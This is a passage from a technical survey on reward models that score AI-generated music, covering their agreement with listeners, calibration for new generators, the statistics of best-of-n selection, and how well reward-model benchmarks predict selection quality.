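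CMI-RM and SongEval-RM are effectively tied on Music Arena, where six pairs separate them. CMI-RM's lead of about 6 percentage points on CMI-Pref is harder to interpret, since only CMI-RM had trained on labels from that dataset. Audiobox-Aesthetics comes closer to CMI-RM there than SongEval-RM does if only its production quality score is used (73.8%). Kim and colleagues trained a version of TuneJury with CMI-RM's encoder, MuQ-MuLan, and it reached 76.8% on CMI-Pref without training on that dataset. Much of CMI-RM's advantage may therefore come from its encoder.

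Small differences in procedure also affect measured accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that the PAM score was 63.1% accurate on Music Arena, four percentage points lower than Kim and colleagues reported.

CMI-RM agrees with 77.8% of the alignment labels in CMI-Pref when the prompt includes a reference recording and 70.2% when it doesn't. Without a reference recording, a CLAP model for music, which only measures the similarity between the text and the audio, does just as well (70.4%). On pairs with lyrics, transcribing the vocals and choosing the clip with fewer wrong words picks the preferred clip only 60% of the time, compared with 76% for CMI-RM.

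### Audio-language models as judges

Gemini's weakness is mostly with vocals. On the 250 instrumental pairs in CMI-Pref, Gemini 2.5 Pro matches 78.8% of the musicality labels and CMI-RM matches 75.6%, a difference within the margin of error. On the 250 vocal pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls to 61.2%, while CMI-RM reaches 80.6%. Gemini 3 Pro has a similar drop on Music Arena, from 76.0% on instrumentals to 62.5% on vocals.

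*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined five smaller, open models on all 2,748 MusicEval clips. The models' quality ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.11 to 0.31, while one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts' at 0.61. The correlation between experts falls to 0.25 among clips from a single generator, so even experts agree only weakly when the range of quality is narrow.

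The researchers tested what the models' ratings depend on by replacing each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. If a rating is based on the audio, it should follow the experts' opinion of the new clip. All five models' alignment ratings did, but only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni gave quality ratings that did. Qwen3-Omni's quality ratings tracked the experts' alignment ratings more closely than the experts' quality ratings.

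Asking the models to choose between two clips worked badly. When the researchers swapped the order, the four smallest models picked the same position again in 69 to 99% of pairs. Qwen3-Omni did this in 25% of pairs and agreed with the experts in 67%. Results also depended on how the instructions were worded. Music Flamingo's correlation with expert quality ratings ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three versions of the same request. A developer who uses such a model to select clips should at least test it in both orders and with several wordings. The study did not cover closed models such as Gemini.

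### Newer judges

Several newer models predict multiple aspects of song quality. *SongBench* (2026) presents one trained on a large set of expert annotations. In *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge*, Guobin Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that the best entries in a competition to predict ratings of AI-generated songs clearly beat the official baseline.

In *MuseCritic*, Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an audio-language model to write a critique of a song before scoring it. They first trained it on critiques written by Gemini 3 Pro, which was shown the expert ratings. They then had the model write its own critiques and trained it to predict the ratings from the song and the critique. On 200 SongEval songs held back from training, MuseCritic's average Spearman correlation with the expert ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a model that predicts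 the ratings directly and about 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The improvement did not carry over to listeners' votes. Zhuang and colleagues compared seven models on 733 Music Arena pairs, a different selection from the 1,340 in CMI-RewardBench:

| Model | Accuracy on 733 pairs |
|---|---|
| MuseCritic | 71.4% |
| CMI-RM | 71.2% |
| SongBench | 71.1% |
| SongEval-RM | 70.8% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | 68.5% |
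| TuneJury | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 53.8% |

Only four pairs separate the top four models, so this test cannot rank them. Qwen3-Omni's result is partly due to the scoring rule, which counts equal scores as errors. Models with very different designs and training data all reach about 71%, which suggests that noise in individual votes now limits the results more than the choice of model does.

### Musicality and alignment overlap

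CMI-RM's scores for musicality and alignment have a Spearman correlation of 0.85, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that the model does not fully separate the two. The human labels also overlap heavily. Annotators preferred the same clip on both criteria in 82% of votes. If the two preferences are normally distributed, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, so CMI-RM may largely be reproducing an overlap in its training labels. For ratings of single clips, Kim and colleagues found a somewhat lower correlation of 0.72 between musicality and alignment across the 913 clips from PAM and MusicEval.

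Because CMI-RM's musicality and alignment scores overlap, averaging them for best-of-n selection adds little information to either one. On Music Arena, the musicality score alone picks the preferred clip 73.4% of the time, the alignment score 69.7% and their average 72.6%. The overlap is most harmful when the best-sounding clip doesn't follow the prompt, because a developer then needs two independent scores.

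TuneJury's single score has a correlation of 0.61 with PAM's musicality ratings but only 0.25 with its alignment ratings. The correlation with musicality rises to 0.67 when TuneJury scores the music without the prompt. PAM's prompts are descriptions of existing recordings, unlike the requests in most of TuneJury's training data. On Music Arena, where the prompts resemble those in the training data, including them raises accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

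CMI-RM predicts musicality preferences better with the prompt than without it. The version Ma and colleagues trained with prompts reached 75.6% accuracy on CMI-Pref, while the version trained without them reached 70.2%. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs with a reference recording. The researchers suggest that a prompt changes what people consider good, so that a muffled sound counts as a stylistic choice if someone asked for lo-fi music. They add that the prompt may instead just give the model statistical clues about how the clip should sound.

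### Genre, language and real recordings

CMI-RM tends to give classical, jazz and pop clips higher musicality scores than electronic or experimental ones. Its accuracy on pairs from the lower-scoring genres is still close to average, probably because both clips in a pair usually share a genre. The bias should therefore matter less for best-of-n than for filtering a whole collection with one threshold, which would remove too much electronic music. CMI-RM also scores alignment more accurately for English prompts than for prompts in languages with less training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a more serious case, a music quality predictor whose scores followed genre rather than quality.

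TuneJury underrates real recordings. Listeners gave the real music in PAM the highest average musicality rating of the five sources, but TuneJury ranks it third, behind two versions of MusicGen. TuneJury ranks the four generators in the same order as the listeners did. Kim and colleagues point out that AIME is the only training source with real recordings, and that those recordings won only about 59% of their comparisons. They also suspect that preference votes reflect factors other than musicality, such as a taste for particular genres or instruments.

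TuneJury can also score silence above real music. It gives white noise about −4, far below the average of −0.18 for 20 real clips, but it gives ten seconds of silence −1.05, which is higher than the lowest-scoring real clip (−1.39). Developers should therefore check separately for failed, silent outputs, which could otherwise beat poor but genuine music.

### Clip length

TuneJury's score depends on the length of the clip. When Kim and colleagues cut eight recordings to different lengths, the average score rose from −0.75 at one second to −0.10 at ten seconds. They advise comparing only clips of the same length. For long songs, TuneJury averages the output of one audio encoder over the whole clip, which hides differences between sections. The other audio encoder uses only one ten-second window, so scoring the same long clip twice can give slightly different results, according to TuneJury's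 project page, *Music, scored the way listeners compare it*.

CMI-RM normally uses the first 120 seconds. Ma and colleagues tested how much accuracy it loses when it gets only the first ten:

| Test set and clip length | First 10 seconds | First 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Music Arena, 60 to 120 seconds | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Music Arena, over 120 seconds | 59.5% | 67.3% |
| CMI-Pref musicality, 60 to 120 seconds | 87.7% | 90.4% |
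| CMI-Pref musicality, over 120 seconds | 76.0% | 73.7% |

On Music Arena, using the whole clip instead of only the opening clearly improves agreement with listeners. On CMI-Pref it makes almost no difference, and for the longest clips the opening alone does slightly better. This fits with how CMI-Pref was labeled. Annotators often chose before a clip ended, and their listening time correlated only weakly with clip length (0.28). A reward model trained on such labels has little chance to learn whether a song develops well or gets worse later.

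### Agreement on newer generators

Some scorers became less accurate on Music Arena during 2025. Between July–August and December, accuracy fell from 69% to 55% for the PAM score and from 68% to 55% for Audiobox-Aesthetics' enjoyment score. CMI-RM and SongEval-RM kept their accuracy much better, although both dipped to about 65% in November.

Kim and colleagues then tested several models on 799 Music Arena pairs from February and March 2026, which are more recent than TuneJury's training data. They later tested TuneJury on 397 pairs from April.

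| Model | CMI-RewardBench votes (2025) | February and March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 53.7% | 64.0% |
| TuneJury, no Music Arena training | 69.1% | 53.9% | not reported |
| TuneJury with MuQ-MuLan, no Music Arena training | 70.0% | 56.7% | not reported |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 56.1% | not reported |

With 799 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so TuneJury was barely better than chance. Training on earlier Music Arena votes had helped on the 2025 pairs but made no difference on the new ones. CMI-RM, which has a different encoder and training data, also dropped, so the cause is not specific to TuneJury.

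Kim and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that TuneJury scores some generators too high or too low overall. Four of the 11 generators in the new votes were missing from its training data: ACE-Step Turbo, two versions of Lyria 3, and Sonauto v3. TuneJury disagreed with 74% of the votes that went against ACE-Step, so it was probably overrating that system. It also underrated MusicGen-medium, an older generator that is not one of those four, so missing training data cannot be the whole explanation.

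The second proposed cause is the CLAP encoder. CLAP's vectors for MusicGen-medium are unusually far from the centre of the training data, so the small network on top receives inputs unlike those it learned to score. MERT's vectors show no such shift. The MuQ-MuLan version did slightly better, which fits this explanation, but the difference is too small to settle the question.

The third is that the new pairs are harder to judge. TuneJury's average score margin fell from 1.15 on its original test pairs to 0.65 in February and March, then rose only slightly, to 0.72, in April. Voters also found many comparisons hard to decide, and about a third of April's votes had no winner. Kim and colleagues suggest that generators have become more similar in quality.

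As a rough estimate, the smaller margins alone would lower TuneJury's agreement from 71% to about 65% in February and March, and to about 67% in April, if it were still as accurate at each margin as it was on the original test pairs. The actual April result of 64% is close to that estimate. The February and March result is about 10 percentage points below it, so harder pairs explain only around a third of the drop from 71%, and most of the rest must come from errors in the scores.

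### Anchor calibration

Anchor calibration, the correction that Kim and colleagues propose for such generator-wide errors, leaves the model unchanged and subtracts a constant β from all of a generator's scores. If clip a comes from system s and clip b from system t, the predicted preference becomes

P(a preferred to b) = σ( (r(a) − β_s) − (r(b) − β_t) )

In an invented example, a clip from a new generator scores 1.2 and one from a familiar generator scores 0.7. The uncorrected model predicts a 62% preference for the new generator's clip. If recent votes show that the model overrates the new generator by 0.8, the clip's corrected score is 0.4 and the prediction falls to 43%, so the familiar generator's clip becomes the predicted favorite.

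The researchers estimate the constants from a small number of new votes. Only the differences between constants affect the predictions, so they set the constant for one familiar generator, the anchor, to zero. They then find the values that best fit the votes, with a penalty on large constants so that a few unusual votes don't produce extreme corrections. The calculation takes less than a second.

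The method was tested on the 598 February and March pairs that included at least one familiar generator. In each of five random splits, half the pairs supplied votes for fitting and the other half were used for testing. Agreement rose from 55.1% without calibration to 57.0% with 10 votes, 58.1% with 30 and about 60% with 100. With 250 votes it was about 61%, still far below the 72% on the 2025 pairs.

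Retraining TuneJury with 250 extra votes also gave 57.0%, which is the basis for the claim that calibration needs 25 times less data. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because retraining had improved agreement by only 1.4 percentage points, and with 299 test pairs in each split, differences of one or two points are uncertain. The gap of about 4 points between the two methods when both use 100 or 250 votes is more convincing.

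The constants from February and March did not help in April. Calibrating with 30 votes lowered April's agreement from 64.0% to 61.1%, and calibrating with all 598 brought it to 64.2%. The corrections changed agreement by −10 to +19 percentage points depending on the generator, and these changes cancelled out overall.

Outdated constants are only part of the reason. When Kim and colleagues fitted new constants to April votes and tested them on other April votes, agreement rose only from 63.4% to 63.8% with 100 votes. TuneJury apparently had little generator-wide error left to correct that month, so the fitted constants mostly added noise. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibration for specific generators that the model scores badly, not as a routine monthly update. A developer can find out whether calibration is needed by holding back some of the new votes and testing whether the correction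 improves agreement on them.

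## What picking the highest-scored sample does

Best-of-n raises the average reward score of the clips it returns, even if the score is unrelated to quality. The improvement that listeners hear depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and how well the scores track those differences. The calculations below assume that scores track quality as well at the top of the range as elsewhere, an assumption that may fail when n is large.

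### Why the selected score always rises

Best-of-n picks the highest-scored of n clips. Adding another clip either leaves the winner in place or replaces it with a higher-scored one. The winning score therefore cannot fall for any set of clips, so its average cannot fall as n grows. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the slightly stronger result that best-of-n scores at least as high as the base generator at every quantile. A measured curve can still dip by chance if the experimenter draws a separate set of clips for each n.

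Picking the highest-scored of several clips raises the average score even when the scores have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a reward model gives every clip a random number between 0 and 1. The average score of the selected clip is n/(n + 1), so it rises from 0.50 with one clip to 0.75 with three and 0.91 with ten, although the music is no better. A rising reward curve is therefore not evidence of better output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this about their own music experiments and treat only the shape of the curve as a finding. Evidence of improvement has to come from a judge that played no part in the selection, preferably human listeners.

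### The win rate with a perfect reward

If the reward model ranks all outputs exactly as the intended judges would, without ties, best-of-n beats a single fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a simple intuition in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Of n + 1 samples drawn, n go to best-of-n and the last is its opponent. Each sample is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

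If two selections are independent, best-of-n beats best-of-m with probability n/(n + m). Even with a perfect reward, best-of-10 beats best-of-3 only 77% of the time.

Ties lower these figures. Beirami and colleagues consider a generator that produces only two outputs, one good and one bad, with equal probability. For large n, selection almost always returns the good output, but half of all single samples are good too. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate cannot exceed 75%. They prove that n/(n + 1) is a general upper bound, and that the win rate falls below it by at most (n − 1)δ/2, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. Two long pieces of generated music are almost never identical, so for music this shortfall is negligible.

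Using the same reward model to pick the sample and judge the comparison makes the test circular, because the formula then gives best-of-10 a 91% win rate whatever the scores measure.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Selection makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Write u for the share of the base generator's outputs that score lower than a given output. As Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show, best-of-n multiplies the probability of that output by

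n × u^(n−1)

With n = 10, the highest-scoring output becomes ten times as likely, and an output in the middle of the range becomes about 50 times less likely.

The KL divergence from the base generator is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected outputs, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). For the best of n samples, log u averages −1/n, so

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

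| n | Win rate over one sample, perfect reward | KL divergence (natural log) | Share of selections from the base generator's top-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.43 | 27% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 65% |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 | 97% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound for a generator with a finite number of possible outputs, though many papers, including that of Stiennon and colleagues, had treated it as always exact. In their two-output example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. At n = 10, the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.40. According to Mroueh, the formula is exact when no two outputs share a score and the scores have a continuous distribution without gaps.

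The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula works well when n²δ is far below 1. If the most likely output has a probability of one in a million, the error at n = 10 is below 0.0002. The error is much larger for a question like "What is the capital of France?", to which a language model gives nearly the same answer every time. Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's values were clearly too high for such prompts with only about 20 samples.

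The formula depends on n but not on the reward model. Selecting by a fixed score unrelated to quality produces the same KL divergence as selecting by a perfect one, so the divergence measures the size of the change, not its benefit. It is still useful for comparing methods. Gui and colleagues calculated the highest win rate any method could achieve for a given KL divergence, with the same reward as the judge, and best-of-n came within one percentage point of it for every n. They also warn that KL divergence can fail to reflect changes people would notice. In their experiments, models with similar estimated divergences produced responses of very different lengths.

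### From pairwise accuracy to expected gain

Real reward models are imperfect, and the normal distribution gives a simple way to estimate what this costs. Take all the clips that a generator could produce for one prompt, and measure both score and true quality in standard deviations (SD) from their averages. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

quality = r × score + √(1 − r²) × noise

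where the noise is independent of the score. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so the noise in the winning clip averages zero. This gives

expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n standard normal values)

The expected maximum is 0.85 for n = 3, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.07 for n = 32. Pairwise accuracy supplies r. Rearranging the earlier formula, accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, gives

r = sin( π × (accuracy − 1/2) )

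It also follows that the win rate over a single sample is the average of Φ( r × M / √(2 − r²) ), where M is the winning score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain at n = 3 (SD) | Gain at n = 10 (SD) | Gain at n = 32 (SD) | Win rate of best-of-10 over one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 55% |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 63% |
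| 71% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 76% |
| 78% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 1.59 | 82% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 91% |

Two of these rows match TuneJury's results. It agreed with listeners on 71% of its original test pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.61. With ten candidates, the expected gain is 0.94 SD, enough to lift an average clip to about the 83rd percentile of the generator's own output. On the votes from February and March 2026, agreement was only 54%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.13 and an expected gain of 0.19 SD. The selected clip then beats a random one about 55% of the time, and a listening test would need roughly 700 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting this advantage.

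The gain is about five times larger in the first case, although the accuracies differ by only 17 percentage points. This is because the gain depends on how far the accuracy is from 50%. Near 50%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.05 SD to the gain from ten candidates.

The winner's score also exaggerates how good the clip is. If a score is true quality plus an independent error, the clip with the highest score probably has a favourable error as well as high quality. On average, only a fraction r² of the winner's score lead over a typical clip reflects better quality. That is 38% at an accuracy of 71% and less than 2% at 54%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. In the normal model, the curse reduces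 the gain but never turns it into a loss, because expected quality rises with n whenever r is positive.

### Two corrections to the estimate

The accuracies above are measured against individual votes, which are noisy measures of true quality. If each voter's impression of a clip is its true quality plus independent noise, the 76% win rate is the chance that one new voter prefers the selected clip to a random one. The chance that the selected clip is truly better is higher, at about 81% for best-of-10 if two voters agree on 75% of pairs, as annotators did in CMI-Pref.

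A more serious problem makes the estimate too high. The r in the formula describes clips that one generator made for one prompt, and Sriraman and Block likewise define a reward model's pairwise error on two samples from the same base generator. Music benchmarks mostly compare clips from different systems, which usually differ more in quality, so an r estimated from benchmark accuracy tends to be too high.

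If the SD of quality is half as large among one generator's clips as among the test clips, and the scoring errors stay the same size, accuracy falls from 71% on the test clips to 62% on the generator's, and r falls from 0.61 to 0.36. Picking the highest-scored of ten clips from that generator then improves quality by 0.56 of the generator's SD, or 0.28 of the test clips' SD. This is less than a third of the 0.94 in the table.

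Variety among the candidates therefore determines how much there is to gain from choosing well and makes the better clips easier to identify. When Ma and colleagues went from one candidate to ten, the enjoyment score from Audiobox-Aesthetics, which they did not use for selection, rose by 0.60 for MusicGen-small but only 0.23 for Stable Audio Open Small. They suggest that selection helps less when the candidates are close in quality.

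Developers can increase variety by making the sampling more random, but this may also make the average clip worse. In the 71% case with ten candidates, a 20% wider spread of quality improves the selected clip by about 0.19 SD on average, or slightly more if the scores also become more accurate. If the average clip gets worse by more than that, the extra variety does harm.

### Keeping the top three of ten

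Top-k filtering keeps more clips than picking only the top one, but their average quality is lower. In a sample of ten standard normal values, the three highest have expected values of 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66, which average 1.07. The expected gain for the three highest-scored clips is therefore 1.07 × r. At an accuracy of 71%, this is 0.65 SD, compared with 0.94 SD for the top clip alone. At 54%, it is 0.13 SD, compared with 0.19 SD. On average, the top three of ten are about as good as the winner of best-of-4.

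If a person makes the final choice, however, filtering can do much better than best-of-n. At an accuracy of 71%, the best of ten clips has the highest score only about 35% of the time, but it is among the three highest-scored clips about 70% of the time. A listener who hears those three and correctly picks the best can expect a gain of about 1.4 SD, compared with 1.54 SD from hearing all ten and 0.85 SD from hearing three random clips. Filtering thus reduces the number of clips the listener hears by 70% and the expected gain by only about a tenth.

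With 54% accuracy, the same procedure gives a gain of a little under 1 SD. Almost all of this gain comes from the listener, since the gain from three random clips is nearly as large.

For fine-tuning data, keeping the top three of ten generations may be worth the lower average, because it gives three times as many examples as keeping only the top one.

### Diminishing returns

Each doubling of n raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. Under the normal model, the increase is 0.56 from one candidate to two, 0.39 from four to eight and 0.30 from 16 to 32. The gain per added candidate falls much faster, because each doubling also requires twice as many new candidates as the last. The second candidate adds 0.56, while the 32nd adds about 0.013. Doubling the gain from ten candidates would take nearly 600 candidates.

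Mroueh derives a general limit behind this pattern. For any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the average reward can rise by at most

SD of the reward × √(2 × KL divergence)

For n = 10, the limit is 1.67 SD and best-of-n reaches 1.54 SD. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so the reward can grow only with the square root of that logarithm. A better selection method cannot exceed this limit, but a generator that occasionally produces exceptional outputs can, because its rewards have a heavier upper tail.

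Gains in real music rewards can level off even sooner. Kim and colleagues tested best-of-n with TuneJury on four music generators, using 100 prompts and up to 32 candidates for each. Going from four candidates to eight raised the average reward by 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the generator. If the rewards were normally distributed, going from 16 to 32 should then have added 0.14 to 0.22. The actual increase was 0.06 to 0.14, with the smallest gain for AudioLDM 2. The generators apparently produce very high-scoring clips less often than they would under a normal distribution, so the table above may overstate the gains for large n even if the reward model stays accurate.

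### Less variety in what people hear

Selection also reduces the variety of the output for a given prompt. With ten candidates, a clip from the lower-scoring half of the generator's range is selected only when all ten come from that half, which happens about once in a thousand prompts. This is desirable if those clips are bad, but some may score low only because the reward model has a slight bias against their style.

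Small differences in average score have a large effect on which clips best-of-n returns. Suppose a request for "upbeat workout music" produces guitar rock and techno equally often, and listeners like both equally. If the reward model scores guitar rock half a standard deviation higher on average, guitar rock makes up about 68% of the clips that best-of-10 returns. Someone who uses the system every day would hear noticeably less techno, with no gain in quality.

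The loss of variety within a prompt may not show up across prompts. Kim and colleagues measured the spread of the selected clips for two of their four generators, AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step, and found that it increased with n. Developers therefore need to compare several selections for the same prompt to find out whether repeated requests give more similar results.

### The cost of generating n samples

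Kim and colleagues needed 12,800 candidate clips to test four generators on only 100 prompts. Because the candidates are independent, a developer with enough hardware can generate them at the same time, so the user may wait little longer than for a single clip. The total computation still grows in proportion to n, but the gain does not.

Drawing clips one at a time and stopping at the first that reaches a chosen score uses computation more efficiently than best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If one clip in ten reaches the threshold, the method needs ten clips on average, the same as best-of-10. With a perfect reward, the selected clip beats a single sample 95% of the time instead of 91%, and under the normal model its expected score rises from 1.54 to 1.75. The method also moves further from the base generator, with a KL divergence of 2.30 instead of 1.40. At equal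 KL divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate.

Rewind-and-repeat also needs a sensible threshold for each prompt, since Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts. Developers would need to cap the number of attempts in case the threshold is too high.

Another option is to do the extra computation during training. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to imitate the output of best-of-8, so that it needed only one sample per request. Training on the highest-scored responses alone barely improved the model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scored response from each set of candidates, and achieved much higher win rates while changing response length relatively little.

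## Whether benchmark scores predict the results of selection

Developers often choose a reward model by its benchmark rank and then use it to select outputs. Benchmark scores distinguish competent reward models from bad ones and roughly predict how well they select, but they are much less reliable for choosing among competent models. The evidence comes from text generation, where researchers have used many reward models to select from the same samples and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores.

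Doubts about this practice go back to at least 2024. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, cite their earlier paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), on the limits of using pairwise comparisons to predict performance in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Qiyao Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper on the "proxy gap", its term for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the outputs it leads to.

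### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test, covering 113 reward models. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real users' questions that other tests had not used. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factuality, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), focus (answering the question asked) and ties, where several answers are equally correct. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

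To test whether these scores predict selection, the researchers used the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including ones for mathematics, coding and factual recall. They then graded the response each reward model scored highest, using the tests' usual scoring methods rather than human judges. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's average benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

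Scores on the factuality prompts best predicted the results of selection, and scores on the mathematics prompts predicted them well in mathematics and coding. Benchmark scores predicted results less well on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PopQA, which tests factual recall. Results on these two tests also correlated less with results on the others, so a general score probably predicts them poorly. Scores on the focus and ties prompts were also weaker predictors, which Malik and colleagues attribute to these prompts testing skills that none of the seven tests measures directly.

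A correlation across reward models doesn't show how much selecting with any of them improved results over a single sample. Malik and colleagues report no single-sample score for the same seven tests. They report an average of 54.1 for the generator, but on a different set of nine tests, so subtracting it from the best-of-16 results would be misleading.

The choice of generator also favoured a high correlation. The researchers tried stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but dropped them because too many of their 16 responses were correct for selection to be a useful test of the reward models. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a generator whose responses vary widely in quality, and is likely to be weaker for better generators.

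### Choosing among competent reward models

A correlation across many reward models can be high simply because some are very bad. Malik and colleagues report scores on five benchmarks, along with best-of-16 results, for 17 reward models that they trained themselves. Three of these are deliberately poor controls, which they trained on data with preferred and rejected responses swapped. The correlations with best-of-16 results, calculated from the published scores, change a great deal when the three controls are left out:

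| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.99 | 0.88 |

RM-Bench uses responses that differ in style and length. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part built from right and wrong answers to five standard tests and another built from people's votes on a public chatbot site. The correctness part overlaps with the best-of-16 tests, which gives it an advantage in predicting their results. The human preference part doesn't have this advantage but still predicts those results best, even though the 14 remaining models score within four points of each other on it.

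The three controls score below all the other models on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, PPE's human preference part, one control scores higher than six of the other 14 models, although it also selected better than two of them. The original RewardBench separates the controls from the other models but is of limited use for ranking the rest. With only 14 models, the order of the benchmarks in the last column is uncertain. Much of RewardBench 2's shortfall comes from two reward models, the only ones trained solely on the Skywork preference data. Without them, its correlation rises to 0.86.

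These two models score 66 and 67 on RewardBench 2 but only 49 and 50 on best-of-16. One of the controls does about as well on best-of-16, though it scores only 41 on the benchmark. The reason doesn't show in the benchmark score because that score is an average over domains. The better of the two models is 22 points ahead of the best model trained from the same starting point on another dataset on focus, but 11 points behind it on factuality, the domain that best predicts the results of selection.

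Of the 17 models, the top three on RewardBench 2 were also the top three at selection, in the same order. But when the researchers used the models to train the same generator by reinforcement learning, these three reached only 54 to 56, while most of the others reached about 60. The top three had a different base model from the generator, which mattered for training but not for selection, so a benchmark has to be checked separately for each use.

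### Human verdicts on every candidate

CheemsBench, a Chinese benchmark by Wen and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on human preference because people judged the candidate responses directly. It has about 2,500 prompts, each with five responses from various language models. Annotators compared the responses three at a time, and an algorithm merged their judgments into a ranking, treating responses as tied where the judgments contradicted each other.

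For the selection test, the researchers took 87 new Chinese prompts and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct write one baseline response and 32 candidates for each. Annotators marked whether each candidate was better than the baseline. These 2,784 marks are enough to calculate the best-of-32 win rate of any reward model, including future ones, without further annotation. Wen and colleagues calculated it for 26 open reward models.

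CheemsBench scores predicted the human win rates better than scores from RewardBench or RMB, another benchmark with English prompts. They also predicted results better on MT-bench and its Chinese version, where Qwen2-7B-Instruct wrote the 32 candidates and GPT-4o judged the results.

Wen and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark in which GPT-4o labelled the same responses. It predicted selection less well than the human-labelled version, so the benefit did not come only from using Chinese prompts. This happened even on the two tests that GPT-4o judged, where its own labels should have had an advantage. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's labels were noisier, since 26 to 32% of them conflicted with the merged ranking, compared with 20 to 22% of the human labels.

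Models that scored higher on RewardBench, the older benchmark, did not always score higher on CheemsBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 93% on RewardBench and RM-Mistral-7B scored 80%, but their overall scores on CheemsBench were almost identical (0.486 and 0.491).

The human test has only 87 prompts, so a win rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish reward models that select about equally well. The marks also show only whether a candidate beats the baseline. Because the baseline is a typical response from the same generator, up to half of the candidates beat it on average, and choosing any of them counts as a full success. The test therefore measures how well a reward model avoids poor responses more than how well it finds the best one.

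### Personal, cultural and clinical preferences

Personalized RewardBench tests whether reward models can predict what an individual user wants. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers by Gemini 3 Flash, one written to address the user's known needs and the other to avoid them. Qiyao Ma and colleagues report that reward models' scores on the benchmark have a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their best-of-16 results, compared with 0.09 for each of two rival benchmarks. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct generated the candidate answers, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judged the selected ones against each user's needs.

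The researchers ranked only six reward models. A random ordering of six models would reach a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time. If the top two models on the benchmark had swapped places, the correlation would have dropped to 0.03, below those of both rivals. The researchers call the rankings statistically robust because they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per topic. That makes the accuracies fairly precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six models.

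They also report a much higher figure, 0.92, on a measure called NDCG, which gives most weight to the top of a ranking. With six models, about two thirds of the maximum NDCG comes from first place, and InternLM2-7B came first on both the benchmark and the selection test. The match was poor further down the ranking, where InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six, at 54%, but came second at selection.

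Unlike RewardBench 2, this experiment shows the gain from selection. The generator's answers scored 0.136 on average without selection and between 0.179 and 0.226 with it, depending on the reward model. The worst of the six reward models therefore raised the score by about a third, and the best raised it by two thirds.

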